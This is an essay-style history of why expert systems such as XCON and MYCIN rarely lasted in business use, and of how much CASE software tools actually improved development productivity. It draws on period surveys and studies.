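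*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year. That is roughly a dozen rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital had developed a new rule language, RIME, for writing its successor.

Many of the changes were unavoidable because Digital kept changing its products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), a study of a later system at AT&T, reports that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast and that the maintainers did not control the timing. A configurator loses much of its value if it cannot handle a new product on the day that product goes on sale.

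Maintainers were also hard to find. Few of the engineers in Digital's first support group knew much about AI, and none knew the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital then started a programme to train people to support the systems, rather than to become AI researchers. It consisted of a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

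Digital could afford to maintain its expert systems. If they saved $40 million a year, as claimed, that was about $680,000 for each of the 59 people who maintained them, well above what a technical employee cost. A company with a hundredth of Digital's orders would have saved perhaps $400,000 a year, but would have needed more than a hundredth of the staff.

### Why did MYCIN stay out of the clinic?

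MYCIN also did well in a formal test, but it never entered routine clinical use. Victor Yu and colleagues published the test in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979. They gave summaries of ten meningitis cases to five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student, who each prescribed treatment. With MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged whether each prescription was acceptable, without knowing its source.

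Each prescriber received 80 judgements. The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 52 times, or 65%. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, the treatment actually given scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%.

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two judgements out of 80, which is far too small a margin to call it better, but it was clearly in the specialists' range and far above the student. The low scores all round also show how much experts disagreed, since the judges found even the top prescriber's choices unacceptable about a third of the time. Comparing MYCIN with a single expert's answers might have made it look much better or much worse.

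The test of MYCIN covered choosing drugs from a written case, which was only part of what a hospital would have needed. On a ward, a physician would have had to type in the facts of each case, many of them already stored in other computers. MYCIN covered only some infections, so the physician would also have needed a fair idea of the problem before consulting it. It ran on a large research computer that most hospitals did not have, and someone would have had to revise its rules as new antibiotics appeared.

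Even a perfect MYCIN might not have saved much work. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, a review of the expert-system boom, argues that solving diagnosis did little for doctors because diagnosis is a small part of their job. Suppose a physician spends a tenth of the day on it. A program that did all of it instantly would free at most a tenth of the day, and less if entering the facts took time. (It might still improve the treatment, of course, which matters more to the patient.)

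XCON had none of these difficulties. Its input was an order that Digital had to process anyway, its output went to a technician who was waiting for it, and configuration was the bottleneck. The two programs reasoned in broadly similar ways and both matched skilled people in tests, so those tests were a poor guide to which one people would use.

### How many systems were in use, and how many lasted?

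Surveys from the period seem to contradict each other. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use and called expert systems "indispensable tools for effective management". A study that followed individual systems for five years found that most were no longer in use.

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, and gathered detailed information about each one. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

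He found mostly managerial reasons for abandonment. Short-lived systems had generally met their technical and economic objectives. The most significant factors were that users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, and the organisation's priorities shifted.

The count of 440 comes from a survey of publications, and companies are much more likely to publish an account of a system that works than of one that nobody uses. They also don't usually publish a second article when they stop using a system. If every successful system led to an article and no failure did, 440 articles could equally have come from 500 attempts or from 5,000. The results looked better still because many of the systems had had little time to fail, as 97% of the papers had appeared since 1986.

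Other sources have similar biases. An annual conference on AI applications, which began in 1989 and is described by Senator, at first accepted only systems already in use. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* asked 74 knowledge engineers, who were partly rating their own work, about the success and benefits of their companies' systems. These sources are good evidence that expert systems could be useful in many fields, but we can't use them to estimate how often attempts succeeded.

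To show how many companies had working expert systems, a survey has to include companies with no success to report. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a British consultancy's report to its member organisations, comes closer to this. Of the 104 members that answered a questionnaire, 13% had an expert system in operation, 62% had one at the pilot, experimental or development stage, 15% were considering one, and 10% had done nothing. So for each organisation with a working system, almost five had one that was not yet in operation. Members interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, which would make the 13% too high for the membership as a whole.

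Suppliers' figures were less reliable. The 20 that answered Butler Cox claimed their products were used in 4,400 applications, but two of them accounted for 3,500 of these. Butler Cox excluded those two suppliers' figures and still concluded that the technology was ready for serious use, although it admitted that only a few systems were providing substantial business benefits.

Few companies had much experience with expert systems, even in a group chosen for its experience. For *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins approached British companies that seemed likely to have interesting applications to describe. The most experienced had 8 to 12 systems in operation, and all of these companies were suppliers or giant corporations. Some famous names in the field had yet to deliver one. In the United States, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) described their team's system in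 *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* as one of very few rule-based systems ever to become operational.

The number of expert systems in use then rose quickly. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter, estimated that American organisations were using several hundred medium-sized and large systems and several thousand smaller ones, mostly for tasks such as help desks and fixing equipment. It described its methods as "less than scientific" and said its earlier estimates had usually been a little high. But even half as many systems would have been a real achievement for a technology that businesses had hardly used ten years before.

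Gill's figure is the best available for how long expert systems lasted, though it has limits too. His catalogue listed systems that had become known as commercial applications, so it probably missed many projects abandoned as prototypes, and including them would raise the failure rate. But his study had no comparison group of ordinary programs from the same years. Companies replace ordinary software as well, and some of the systems that disappeared may have served their purpose. Losing two-thirds in five years seems high for programs that had met their objectives, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much of that loss was specific to expert systems.

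### Why did companies let working systems lapse?

Gill's reasons are managerial, whereas the usual explanation is that the technology was too limited. Senator, for example, lists brittleness, lack of common sense, inability to learn, trouble with uncertain information, and the cost of development and maintenance. The two explanations partly overlap, because several of these technical limits led to abandonment by making the systems hard to manage.

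People at the time mentioned the difficulty of gathering knowledge more than any other obstacle. McDermott found that experts could not simply list what they knew. They recalled a piece of knowledge when they saw a configuration that was wrong because that knowledge was missing. For two subtasks they swore they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as fixed routines. They were mistaken, and the next version had to replace the routines with rules. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins describe a different problem, in which managers put forward a head-office specialist who had not done the job recently.

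This work was expensive, and Senator argues that it ruined the business of selling shells, because customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their own field. But the expense does not explain why companies abandoned systems they had already paid for. XCON took less than a person-year to reach its test, and the typical British system took between three person-months and two person-years. Those are modest costs for a large company, and by 1987 companies had already paid them for the systems in Gill's catalogue.

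Upkeep is a better explanation. Polit thought it was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and he warned that a system nobody updated would quickly become obsolete. If half of XCON's rules needed changing each year, a year without maintenance would have left it wrong about a large share of Digital's products. When a field changes that fast, a system soon stops working correctly after its developers leave. Gill's respondents could therefore truthfully say that a system had met its technical objectives and was abandoned because the people who understood it had left.

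D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins took a milder view of upkeep, calling it a serious responsibility but "far less onerous" than for large COBOL programs. Most of the systems they saw were small, and some probably dealt with subjects that changed slowly. A few dozen rules for finding faults in a pump, for example, may stay correct for as long as the pump is in use. XCON, by contrast, had many rules and a subject that changed quickly. The burden seems to have depended on the number of rules and how fast the subject changed, so the systems that did the most valuable work were often the hardest to maintain.

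Expert systems were also brittle, meaning their performance dropped sharply outside a narrow task. This made the burden worse because they usually gave no warning when a case fell outside their rules. The remedy is to add rules, as McDermott did for awkward orders and Digital's staff did after every valid problem report. XCON had people who checked its diagrams, a form for reporting faults and a team to correct them. Without such arrangements, users would keep getting the same wrong answers and stop consulting the program, which Gill would have recorded as a lack of user acceptance.

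McDermott spent two years telling people at Digital that XCON would need a long apprenticeship and would make occasional mistakes even after that. He thought they had accepted the apprenticeship but not the mistakes. Many still thought of XCON as a program that someone could finish, rather than as an expert that would never be finished.

Many expert systems also ran separately from the computers that held a company's records. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation, which different agents may handle over several days. That work depends on a database, and an expert system that can't read and update it is of little use. Cutter Information Corp. reported that in 1989 companies were choosing tools that ran on their mainframes and worked with their other software, while sellers of stand-alone tools struggled.

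AT&T's configurator for telephone equipment, PROSE, shows the value of such links. Before PROSE, a manually prepared specification for one product took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. PROSE could produce price quotations, place orders, start billing and send specifications to the factory, because its builders had connected it to the company's mainframe systems. Sales staff, engineers and customer-service clerks used three different interfaces to the same store of product knowledge. Much of the benefit came from everyone working from one up-to-date version, which a stand-alone adviser could not have provided.

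A system also needed somebody with authority to defend it. Digital refused to fund XCON until it had seen a prototype, which existed only because Carnegie Mellon could afford speculative work. After the demonstration, Dennis O'Connor, a manufacturing manager, became XCON's main sponsor and set up a steering committee. McDermott believed that a few determined opponents could have stopped the project. It avoided making enemies partly because its sponsors were careful not to let anyone expect more than it could deliver. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found British projects that depended too heavily on a single departmental manager. When such a manager changed jobs, the successor would have inherited the system's continuing costs without a personal reason to pay them, which fits the shifts in priorities that Gill reported.

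Many systems would have been hard to justify anyway, because they did only a small part of someone's job. Saving a specialist an hour a week did not cover the cost of a knowledge engineer to maintain the system. XCON saved enough to cover its maintenance because it handled tens of thousands of orders. Buyers of I-CASE tools later faced a similar calculation, but an expert system's subject matter was often unique to one department, so no other customer shared the cost.

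All these obstacles affected whether the benefits exceeded the running costs. A prototype could succeed without overcoming most of them, which is why many companies had impressive demonstrations but few had lasting systems. Confusion about how much the programs could do without supervision may have added to the disappointment, but Gill did not report it among the main reasons for abandoning systems.

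### Why did databases spread when expert systems did not?

Relational databases, which store records in linked tables, are a useful comparison because they started in much the same way as expert systems. According to Communications of the ACM, both technologies began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed. Industrial and academic laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, start-ups near universities sold them, and both led to Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. IBM Research and the University of California, Berkeley, did the crucial work on relational databases. Relational databases became the standard way to store corporate data, and Oracle became one of the most successful companies in the world, while the market for expert-system software collapsed.

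The column's explanation is that buyers lacked the necessary skills. They had bought a technology meant to automate expertise, but found they had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain it when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

The need for specialist skills can't fully explain why most expert systems were abandoned, because databases need specialists too. The difference is partly that database skills transfer more easily. Someone who learns to design tables and write queries at a bank can do the same at a hospital, while a knowledge engineer who makes that move can reuse the inference engine but has to write new rules.

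XCON allows a closer comparison because it contained both component data and rules. The component data consisted of 420 entries, each with a name and about eight properties. Collecting it took three person-months, mostly because Digital had never put the information in one place. The people who maintained the data needed no special training. Those who maintained the rules needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language, and they had to understand how a new rule would affect a computation of a thousand steps. A wrong entry for a cable would cause errors in orders that used that cable, while a wrong rule could affect any order that met its conditions.

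Companies also already had most of the data they needed to fill a database, because they had to record orders, payments and stock to do business. Filling one mostly meant moving those records. Hardly any companies had written down their specialists' rules of thumb, which an expert system needed. Companies could also use a database to answer questions they hadn't planned for, so they could divide its cost among dozens of uses. The rules for configuring a VAX were useful for little else, and companies usually had to justify the whole cost of an expert system by a single use.

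Perhaps the most important difference between expert systems and databases is that an inference engine can work properly and still be wrong about the case at hand, because it returns only what follows from its rules. A database that works properly returns the records that match a query, whatever the subject. Buyers could therefore judge a database product in general, but they had to test every expert system separately and keep testing it as the world changed.

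### Rules inside other software

Some of the technology became infrastructure under other names. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, but he regards the stand-alone expert system as a dead end. On this view, the 1980s companies mistakenly sold a useful component as a complete product.

Configuration is the clearest case of expert systems developing into mainstream software. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces a line from rule-based programs such as XCON, through systems that describe the product itself, to mainstream configuration software and tools for customising mass-produced goods. Suppliers later sold configurators as part of business-software packages that also handled accounts, stock and production. Datamation's *Configuring success* describes one such configurator as an engine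 that a company loads with its own product rules, much as buyers of expert-system shells had once added their own rules. One customer, Lorin, a metal company with annual revenue of about $70 million, said the configurator was a very small but vital component of the package.

A company like Lorin could never have supported 59 specialists. Its supplier maintained the engine and the links to the rest of the software, and spread the cost across many customers. Lorin still had to supply its own product rules, so the problem of gathering knowledge remained, but it was smaller, and companies in this field already write much of that knowledge down.

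How much credit expert systems deserve for this depends on what counts as a descendant. Programmers were writing if-then statements long before MYCIN, so a program can contain business rules without owing anything to the work at Stanford. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that people generally kept the term "knowledge-based" for systems that store their knowledge explicitly and can use it with some flexibility. In their example, a payroll program doesn't qualify because its tax rules are in a form fitted to one use, and programmers would have to recode them before it could advise an employee on how two more deductions would change the tax. Configurators that customers fill with their own rules do meet the test.

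The survival of rules is evidence that the technique was useful, but much weaker evidence that expert systems achieved their original goal. Companies found rules useful for checking orders and enforcing policies, but mostly did not use them for what advocates of expert systems had offered, which was to replace the judgement of doctors, engineers or financial specialists.

According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, American forces used an AI program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1991 to plan transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, items of cargo and people at a time. DART produced plans in hours that had taken weeks by older methods. DARPA stated that this one application had more than repaid its 30 years of investment in AI.

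DARPA had paid for the research and had an incentive to report a good return, and the statement includes no calculation. According to the Commerce Department, total federal spending on AI research was about $150 million a year in the early 1990s. As a rough estimate, if DARPA's share had averaged $50 million a year over 30 years, the total would be $1.5 billion. To recover that amount, DART would have had to save the equivalent of 2.5% of the war's cost of about $60 billion.

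The statement isn't absurd for a program that sped up the movement of an army, but it is best taken as evidence that a major user found DART extremely valuable, rather than as a calculation of money saved. Putting a monetary value on the faster planning would require knowing what the planners would have done without DART, how much later the forces would have arrived, and what the delay would have cost.

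DART was also a planning and scheduling tool, so its success is weak evidence about rules taken from interviews with specialists. It is better evidence about research funding, where a few large successes can make up for the money spent on many failures. DARPA could count DART's benefits against everything it had spent on AI. A company with one little-used expert system had no other AI projects to offset the cost, so it made sense to stop paying for maintenance.

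## Did CASE tools make software faster or cheaper to build?

A few projects built with CASE tools were much cheaper. Across many companies, though, the most thorough study found no clear effect on labour cost, and heavy users of the tools tended to finish later than planned. Suppliers had led buyers to expect far more. Butler Cox (1991), the British consultancy that had earlier surveyed its members about expert systems, called its opening chapter "CASE is popular, but not a success" and listed claims ranging from tenfold productivity to error-free applications.

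Banker and Kauffman (1991), in *Reuse and Productivity in Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering*, collected claims about how much CASE tools raised productivity. IBM put the gain from its own tools at 20% to 30%, Sony reported 600% for a limited range of applications, and the popular press reported gains as high as 10,000%. In a magazine survey of 196 firms that used CASE, 74% had no programme for measuring productivity, so they could not check such figures against their own experience.

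*A critique of the methods for measuring the impact of CASE software* faulted existing studies for relying on developers' opinions of the tools. The studies included neither the views of people who used the finished systems nor measurements of the software itself.

### Four years of projects at 15 companies

Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer (1997), in *The effective use of automated application development tools*, did both. They began following more than 100 projects at 22 sites of 15 large companies in the United States and Canada. All were business applications with a planned duration of 12 to 18 months, and between them the teams used more than 20 different CASE tools. The results come from the 57 projects that reached completion and went into service. The researchers visited every quarter for four years, surveyed more than 2,000 people, and judged each project in four ways:

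- **Stakeholder rating:** managers with an interest in the project assessed its quality, productivity and speed when the system was introduced.
- **User satisfaction:** the people who worked with the system gave their opinion four to six months later.
- **Labour cost per function point:** a function point is a unit of software size based on what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces. It allows comparisons between programs in different languages.
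- **Schedule slippage:** this is the overrun as a percentage of the planned time, so a four-month project that took six months slipped by 50%.

Team members also reported how often they used each kind of tool, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (daily). Use of every kind of tool fell after teams finished the design, although the researchers had expected them to turn to code generators and testing tools at that point.

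Tool use alone had no detectable effect on labour cost or user satisfaction. Teams that used coding and testing tools more were more likely to run late, and use of these tools explained about a fifth of the variance in delays. Together with process-management tools, they explained more than half of the variance in stakeholder ratings.

The best-known result concerns structured methods, the formal analysis and design techniques that most CASE tools automated. In their introduction, Guinan and colleagues report a "50 percent performance improvement" for teams that made extensive use of both tools and methods, but their detailed results include no such improvement. For those teams, the use of design tools, project-management tools and structured methods together explained 51% of the variance in stakeholder ratings and 58% of the variance in slippage. Heavier use was associated with higher stakeholder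 ratings and later delivery, but had no significant relationship with labour cost or user satisfaction.

Variance explained measures how well one thing predicts another, not the size of an improvement. If every team scored between 5.0 and 5.2 out of 7, tool use could explain all the variance in the scores while barely changing them. The 50% in the introduction is probably the 51% from the results, wrongly described as a gain in performance.

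Even the 51% and 58% may be too high. The researchers had slippage figures for only 29 projects, and the projects that used both tools and methods heavily were a subset of those. If that subset had 15 projects, three random variables would explain about a fifth of the variance on average, and more if they were the best three from a longer list.

Guinan and colleagues also concluded that CASE tools improve the work of well-organised teams and make disorganised ones more chaotic. Teams that used few structured methods had lower ratings and higher costs, but the results for this group were not statistically significant. The idea is plausible, since a tool that enforces a method is a nuisance to a team that does not follow one, but it still needs better evidence.

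Some of the other results surprised the researchers:

- **Training:** teams with more training in their tools had more satisfied users but slipped further behind schedule. When teams also had general training in methods and project management, heavier tool use went with less slippage. Most had little of either, and the average for tool training was under two days, often months before anyone used the tool.
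- **Design quality:** teams with better design documents used the tools less. In later interviews, many developers said there had been too much excitement about CASE, which had put them off. The developers had rated the documents themselves, so this result may partly reflect how confident they were.
- **Coordination:** teams that worked together closely also used the tools less. Their users were more satisfied, but their labour costs were higher.
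- **Project size:** heavier tool use went with greater user satisfaction on large projects, while the tools seemed hardly worthwhile on small ones. Companies had commonly tried CASE on small pilot projects first, which may have been the worst place to look for a benefit.

Nobody assigned the tools or the training at random, so these results can't establish, for example, that tool training delays projects unless general training comes with it. A manager might send a team on a course because its project already looked difficult, and the project would then run late with or without the course. The study also leaves out projects that never finished, so it can't show whether CASE tools made cancellation less or more likely.

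Another problem with slippage is that it depends on the plan as well as the work. Suppose a project would take 16 months by the old methods, but its manager believes the supplier's claims about the tool and promises it in 10. If the team delivers in 14 months, the tool has saved two months, yet the project has slipped by 40%. Guinan and colleagues thought unrealistic expectations of this kind might explain some of the delays. The study is therefore good evidence that CASE did not reliably deliver the time savings managers had planned on, but weaker evidence that it slowed projects down.

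### How long did the tools take to pay for themselves?

The delays may also have occurred because teams were still learning the tools. Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, argued that the first project with a new tool usually costs more than it would have with the old methods. Companies adopting a new technology often expected productivity to stay level at first and then rise. When it fell instead, they were liable to abandon the tool before it produced any net benefit.

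Estimates of how long the fall in productivity would last varied. One research firm predicted that productivity would return to its old level after about six months, while another predicted more than a year. An estimate for a mix of tools from different suppliers was more than two years. In a survey of CASE users, over a third of those with back-end tools said they were fully proficient within one or two months, though proficiency is easier to claim than productivity. Kemerer thought time might be the wrong measure, because people learn by completing projects.

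A report in the trade publication CASE Outlook offered a rule of thumb that output would be half its normal level for six months, normal for the next six, and 30% to 50% above normal after that. The table shows the cumulative loss and gain in months of normal output.

| Period | Output compared with the old methods | Total gain or loss by the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Months 1–6 | 50% | −3 months |
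| Months 7–12 | 100% | −3 months |
| Months 13–18, if the gain is 50% | 150% | 0 |
| Months 13–22, if the gain is 30% | 130% | 0 |

The team loses three months of output in the first half-year and recovers none of it in the second. After that, a 50% gain in output would make up the loss in six months and a 30% gain would do so in ten, so the company breaks even 18 to 22 months after it starts. A sensible manager reviewing the tool at one year would see that the team had done nine months' work in twelve and was no faster than before, and might cancel it just before it began to help.

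After one year, a tool that would never help looked the same as one that would help later. CASE Outlook admitted that it had no quantitative studies to go on, and Kemerer knew of no published data on the learning curve for CASE. The advice to wait two years also assumed that a gain would eventually come, which was the point in dispute. Managers who were given this advice could not tell whether it was sound or an excuse.

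The break-even point is later still if the price of the tools is included. *Issues in Tool Acquisition* (Zarrella, Smith and Morris, 1991), a report from the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduced a projected budget for equipping 150 engineers. The initial cost was about $1.5 million, including workstations and training, followed by $347,000 a year. The budget allowed $50,000 a year for the salary and benefits of support staff. If an engineer cost the same, the whole group would cost $625,000 a month, and three lost months of output would cost almost $1.9 million, more than the entire initial budget. Adding the lost output to the initial budget moves the break-even point to between two and three years after purchase. Zarrella and colleagues called the research on whether such tools worked "inconclusive", and thought it unclear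 whether the long-term benefits justified the cost.

Learning a CASE tool often took so long because users also had to learn the method behind it. *Lessons Learned Applying CASE Methods/Tools To Ada Software Development Projects* (Blumberg and Randall, 1993) describes an IBM team that maintained the ground software for the Global Positioning System. One engineer on the team had no time for classes and learned a diagramming tool from an online tutorial, books and a few days of practice. That was enough for the basic features, but not for object-oriented analysis, the unfamiliar method the engineer was supposed to use the tool for. Blumberg and Randall concluded that this required formal classes.

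The same team was also learning a new programming language and a new military documentation standard. Adapting the tools to the customer's requirements took several person-months and was still unfinished. None of this was in the original plan, because the team had chosen the language and the tools after the project began. A measured fall in productivity on such a project would be weak evidence about the tools, since so much else had changed at once.

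### Was coding ever the main cost?

Learning curves might delay the gains from CASE tools, but Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, gave a reason why the gains might always be small. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

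Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essence and accidents. The essence is working out the data, the rules and the connections between them in full detail. The accidents are the difficulties of expressing this in a form that a computer can run, such as awkward languages or long waits for test results. He thought most of the big past gains had come from removing accidents. By most accounts, high-level languages had made programmers at least five times as productive, because they no longer had to think about registers and memory locations. But an accident can be removed only once, and he believed most of the remaining work was essence.

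Suppose a tool speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. If the job used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The job as a whole is faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In his 1975 book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks had given a rule of thumb in which coding took a sixth of the schedule. The rest went on planning and testing. With *p* at one sixth, the formula gives disappointing results even for a perfect code generator:

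| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | That part twice as fast | That part ten times as fast | That part instant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One sixth | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| One half | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Nine tenths | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Instant coding makes the project 1.2 times as fast, which saves a sixth of the time. Most of that saving comes from the first tenfold improvement, so perfecting the generator after that adds very little. The last row is the basis for Brooks's tenfold test. Eliminating accidents can make a project ten times as fast only if they take up at least nine tenths of the work, and Brooks did not believe they did.

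The formula also assumes the other work stays the same. With I-CASE it often grew, because developers had to describe the whole system in enough detail for the generator. If everything except coding took a fifth longer, the saving from instant coding would disappear (5/6 × 1.2 = 1).

Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. He argued that clients do not know exactly what they want and cannot specify it correctly until they have tried some versions. The consistency checks in a toolset such as IEF do not help with this. Brooks expected some benefit from shared databases that tracked a project's many details, much like the repository of an I-CASE toolset. But he thought the big problems had been solved first, and that the return on better tools "must be marginal".

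### Could tools help with design as well?

Supporters of CASE replied, with good reason, that many of their tools were not for coding. Butler Cox (1988) noted that CASE tools mostly automated structured analysis and design, and that suppliers were only then extending them forwards to programming and back to planning. Under the formula, a tool that made every stage 30% faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.2 for a tool that made coding instant.

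It is unclear whether the tools sped up design. Drawing and checking a diagram takes less time with a tool than on paper, but most of the effort of design goes into deciding what the diagram should contain. Brooks also thought diagrams represented software poorly. A diagram could show the flow of data or the order of steps, for example, but a program has many such structures at once, and a drawing of all of them would be unreadable. He remarked that programmers usually drew flow charts after writing the program. The GPS team similarly used one of its CASE tools to produce diagrams for the design document from finished code.

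Guinan and colleagues found some support for a more modest version of the reply. Teams that combined tools with structured methods delivered their systems late, but stakeholders were happier with them. If the tools led teams to analyse the customer's needs more carefully, the benefit would have been a better system, which measures of speed and cost would not have shown.

Faster coding may also help with design indirectly. If clients can't say what they want until they have tried something, a tool that produces a working version in days lets them find out sooner. Brooks recommended quick prototypes for this reason. The formula does not capture this benefit because it assumes that the team goes through the same steps as before, only faster. With quick prototypes, a team can specify less in advance and avoid building the wrong thing.

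Brooks was also more hopeful about expert systems than his title might suggest. He thought they could advise programmers on testing and the causes of errors, and pass on the experience of the best programmers to beginners. Because the gap between the best practice and the average was very wide, he considered this "no small contribution". But building such systems depended on finding experts who could explain why they did things, a difficulty that builders of other expert systems also faced.

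Some people rejected Brooks's argument, including the software developer Brad Cox, who wrote in a preface to an online copy of the essay that he had founded a company on his disagreement with its main conclusion. The subtitle of Cox's book, *Objects as Property on the Electronic Frontier*, suggests that his alternative was a trade in ready-made software parts. The strongest evidence for large gains from CASE also came from reusing parts.

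### A tenfold gain at an investment bank

First Boston, an investment bank in New York, could not find a CASE toolset that suited it, so in 1986 it began building its own, called High Productivity Systems (HPS). It committed $65 million to the toolset and new trading applications. Developers wrote in a single simple language, and HPS generated code for personal computers, minicomputers and mainframes. Every screen, rule and report went into a central repository, where other developers could find and reuse it.

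Banker and Kauffman measured 20 projects from the first two years. They weighted the averages by project size and found the following output, in function points per person-month:

| Type of system | Year 1 | Year 2 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Online | 32.1 | 135.4 | 4.2 times |
| Batch | 9.4 | 38.4 | 4.1 times |
| All projects | 15.6 | 121.6 | 7.8 times |

Online systems respond to users as they work, while batch systems process accumulated records in one run. The overall increase is much larger than the increase for either type because online systems, which were always more productive, went from 27% of the labour in the first year to 86% in the second. If their share had stayed at 27%, the second-year average would have been about 65, or just over four times the first-year figure.

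A fourfold increase in a year is still remarkable, and Banker and Kauffman thought the total gain was larger. They compared their results with an estimate of eight to ten function points per person-month before HPS. First Boston had not measured its own productivity then, so the estimate came from consultants' figures for other large financial institutions, though the bank's project managers believed it applied to them too. But when seven of those managers compared HPS with traditional tools for building complex applications, they thought the traditional tools would take 115% longer on average, which makes HPS little more than twice as fast.

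In one pilot project, the apparent speedup from a CASE tool depended heavily on which estimate it was compared with. *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)* (Banker and Kauffman, 1992) reports that one developer with about six months' experience of the tool, HPS, built a sales-tracking system for a retailer in six weeks. Project managers had estimated ten weeks for a simpler version with traditional tools, while an outside consulting firm estimated at least two years for a version with minimal features. Nobody built the system with traditional tools to check these estimates, which imply that HPS was about 1.7 times or at least 17 times as fast.

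Even the measured output should be read with care. The developer finished the last task at about three times her average rate, which Banker and Kauffman discounted because she was going on holiday at the end of that week. In the main study, they left out a 21st project with very low productivity, which had suffered from changing specifications and interruptions. Those problems are common in software, so a fair average would include some projects that had them. The people who gave Banker and Kauffman access to the data included Gene Bedell, who had proposed HPS, and Vivek Wadhwa, who had led much of its technical development.

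Despite all this, HPS almost certainly helped. The output of the later online projects was far above what the consultants considered normal, and errors in the baseline probably don't explain all of the difference. It is less clear whether HPS saved money. At eight to ten function points per person-month, the 20 projects would have needed roughly 230 to 285 person-years, but they took about 55. If a programmer in New York cost $100,000 a year, the saving was around $17 million to $23 million. That is well short of $65 million, but the $65 million also paid for applications. The bank could also keep using HPS and sell what it had built. In 1988 it sold its trading software to a competitor, Kidder Peabody.

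Banker and Kauffman attributed most of the gain to reuse. The share of new objects in an application fell from 55% in the first year to 25% in the second. In their statistical model, halving that share was associated with almost four times as many function points for the same labour. Part of this relationship may come from the measure itself, since an application with many similar screens will score highly on both reuse and function points, whatever the tool has contributed. Reuse from the shared repository also can't explain the whole gain, because the developer of the retail system took nothing from other projects and still produced 149 function points per person-month.

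Where reuse did matter, the result still fits Brooks's argument. Reusing a tested screen avoids both designing and coding it, so the saving is not limited to the coding share in the formula. Brooks himself wrote that the most radical way to construct software was not to construct it at all. He was thinking mainly of buying packaged software, but reusing a screen spreads its development cost in the same way.

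Programmers did not automatically reuse code just because they had a repository. *Factors Affecting Code Reuse*, a study of a large financial institution, found that programmers were still missing many opportunities for reuse after two years with an I-CASE system designed to support it. The institution had provided the technology without changing how it organised the work. At First Boston, whoever first wrote an object had to make sure it worked in other people's applications. Developers found this hard to guarantee, so they encouraged colleagues to copy an object, change it slightly and rename it. The colleague then became responsible for the copy, and the bank had two nearly identical objects to maintain.

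## Why were CASE tools bought and then left unused?

*The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991), a Butler Cox paper, reports that worldwide sales of CASE tools almost quadrupled between 1987 and 1990, to an estimated $750 million a year, but it calls CASE popular rather than successful. Kemerer quotes a study which found that, one year after organisations introduced CASE, 70% of the tools and techniques had never been used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity.

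These percentages are hard to interpret because Kemerer does not describe the study or its sample. They are also percentages of tools, not companies. A company that used two tools every day and ignored eight others would have 80% non-use, even if those two were worth the price of all ten.

### How many organisations used the tools?

For *Promise and Problems*, Howard and Rai (1993) wrote to 2,740 computing departments in the United States. They concluded that companies had bought CASE very widely but, with rare exceptions, were not yet using it routinely. Departments used diagramming aids the most and made least use of reverse-engineering tools, which recover a design from existing code.

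Other surveys disagree about how many organisations used CASE at all:

| Survey | Sample | Used CASE | Extent of use |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Jones, 1991 | 80 replies from 75 members of a Butler Cox productivity service | 88% | 27% of development work |
| American survey cited by Jones | 300 organisations | 80% | 10% of development work |
| Survey cited by Kemerer | 63 leading organisations | 24% | Not given |
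| Later American mail survey | 350 usable replies from 1,560 computing executives | 13% | About 60% of development tasks, but few projects |

The 13% represents 46 organisations. In one place, the published results have the figures reversed, with 304 users and 46 non-users. But the published share of non-users with the smallest departments is 43.42%, which is 132 out of 304. No whole number out of 46 gives that percentage, so 46 users is almost certainly right.

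Much of the disagreement probably comes from the samples. Butler Cox's members were paying for advice on software productivity and were likely to have tried the tools, whereas the mail survey reached many departments with ten staff or fewer. The surveys may also have defined CASE use differently. Under a broad definition, a company with one analyst using a diagramming package would count as a user.

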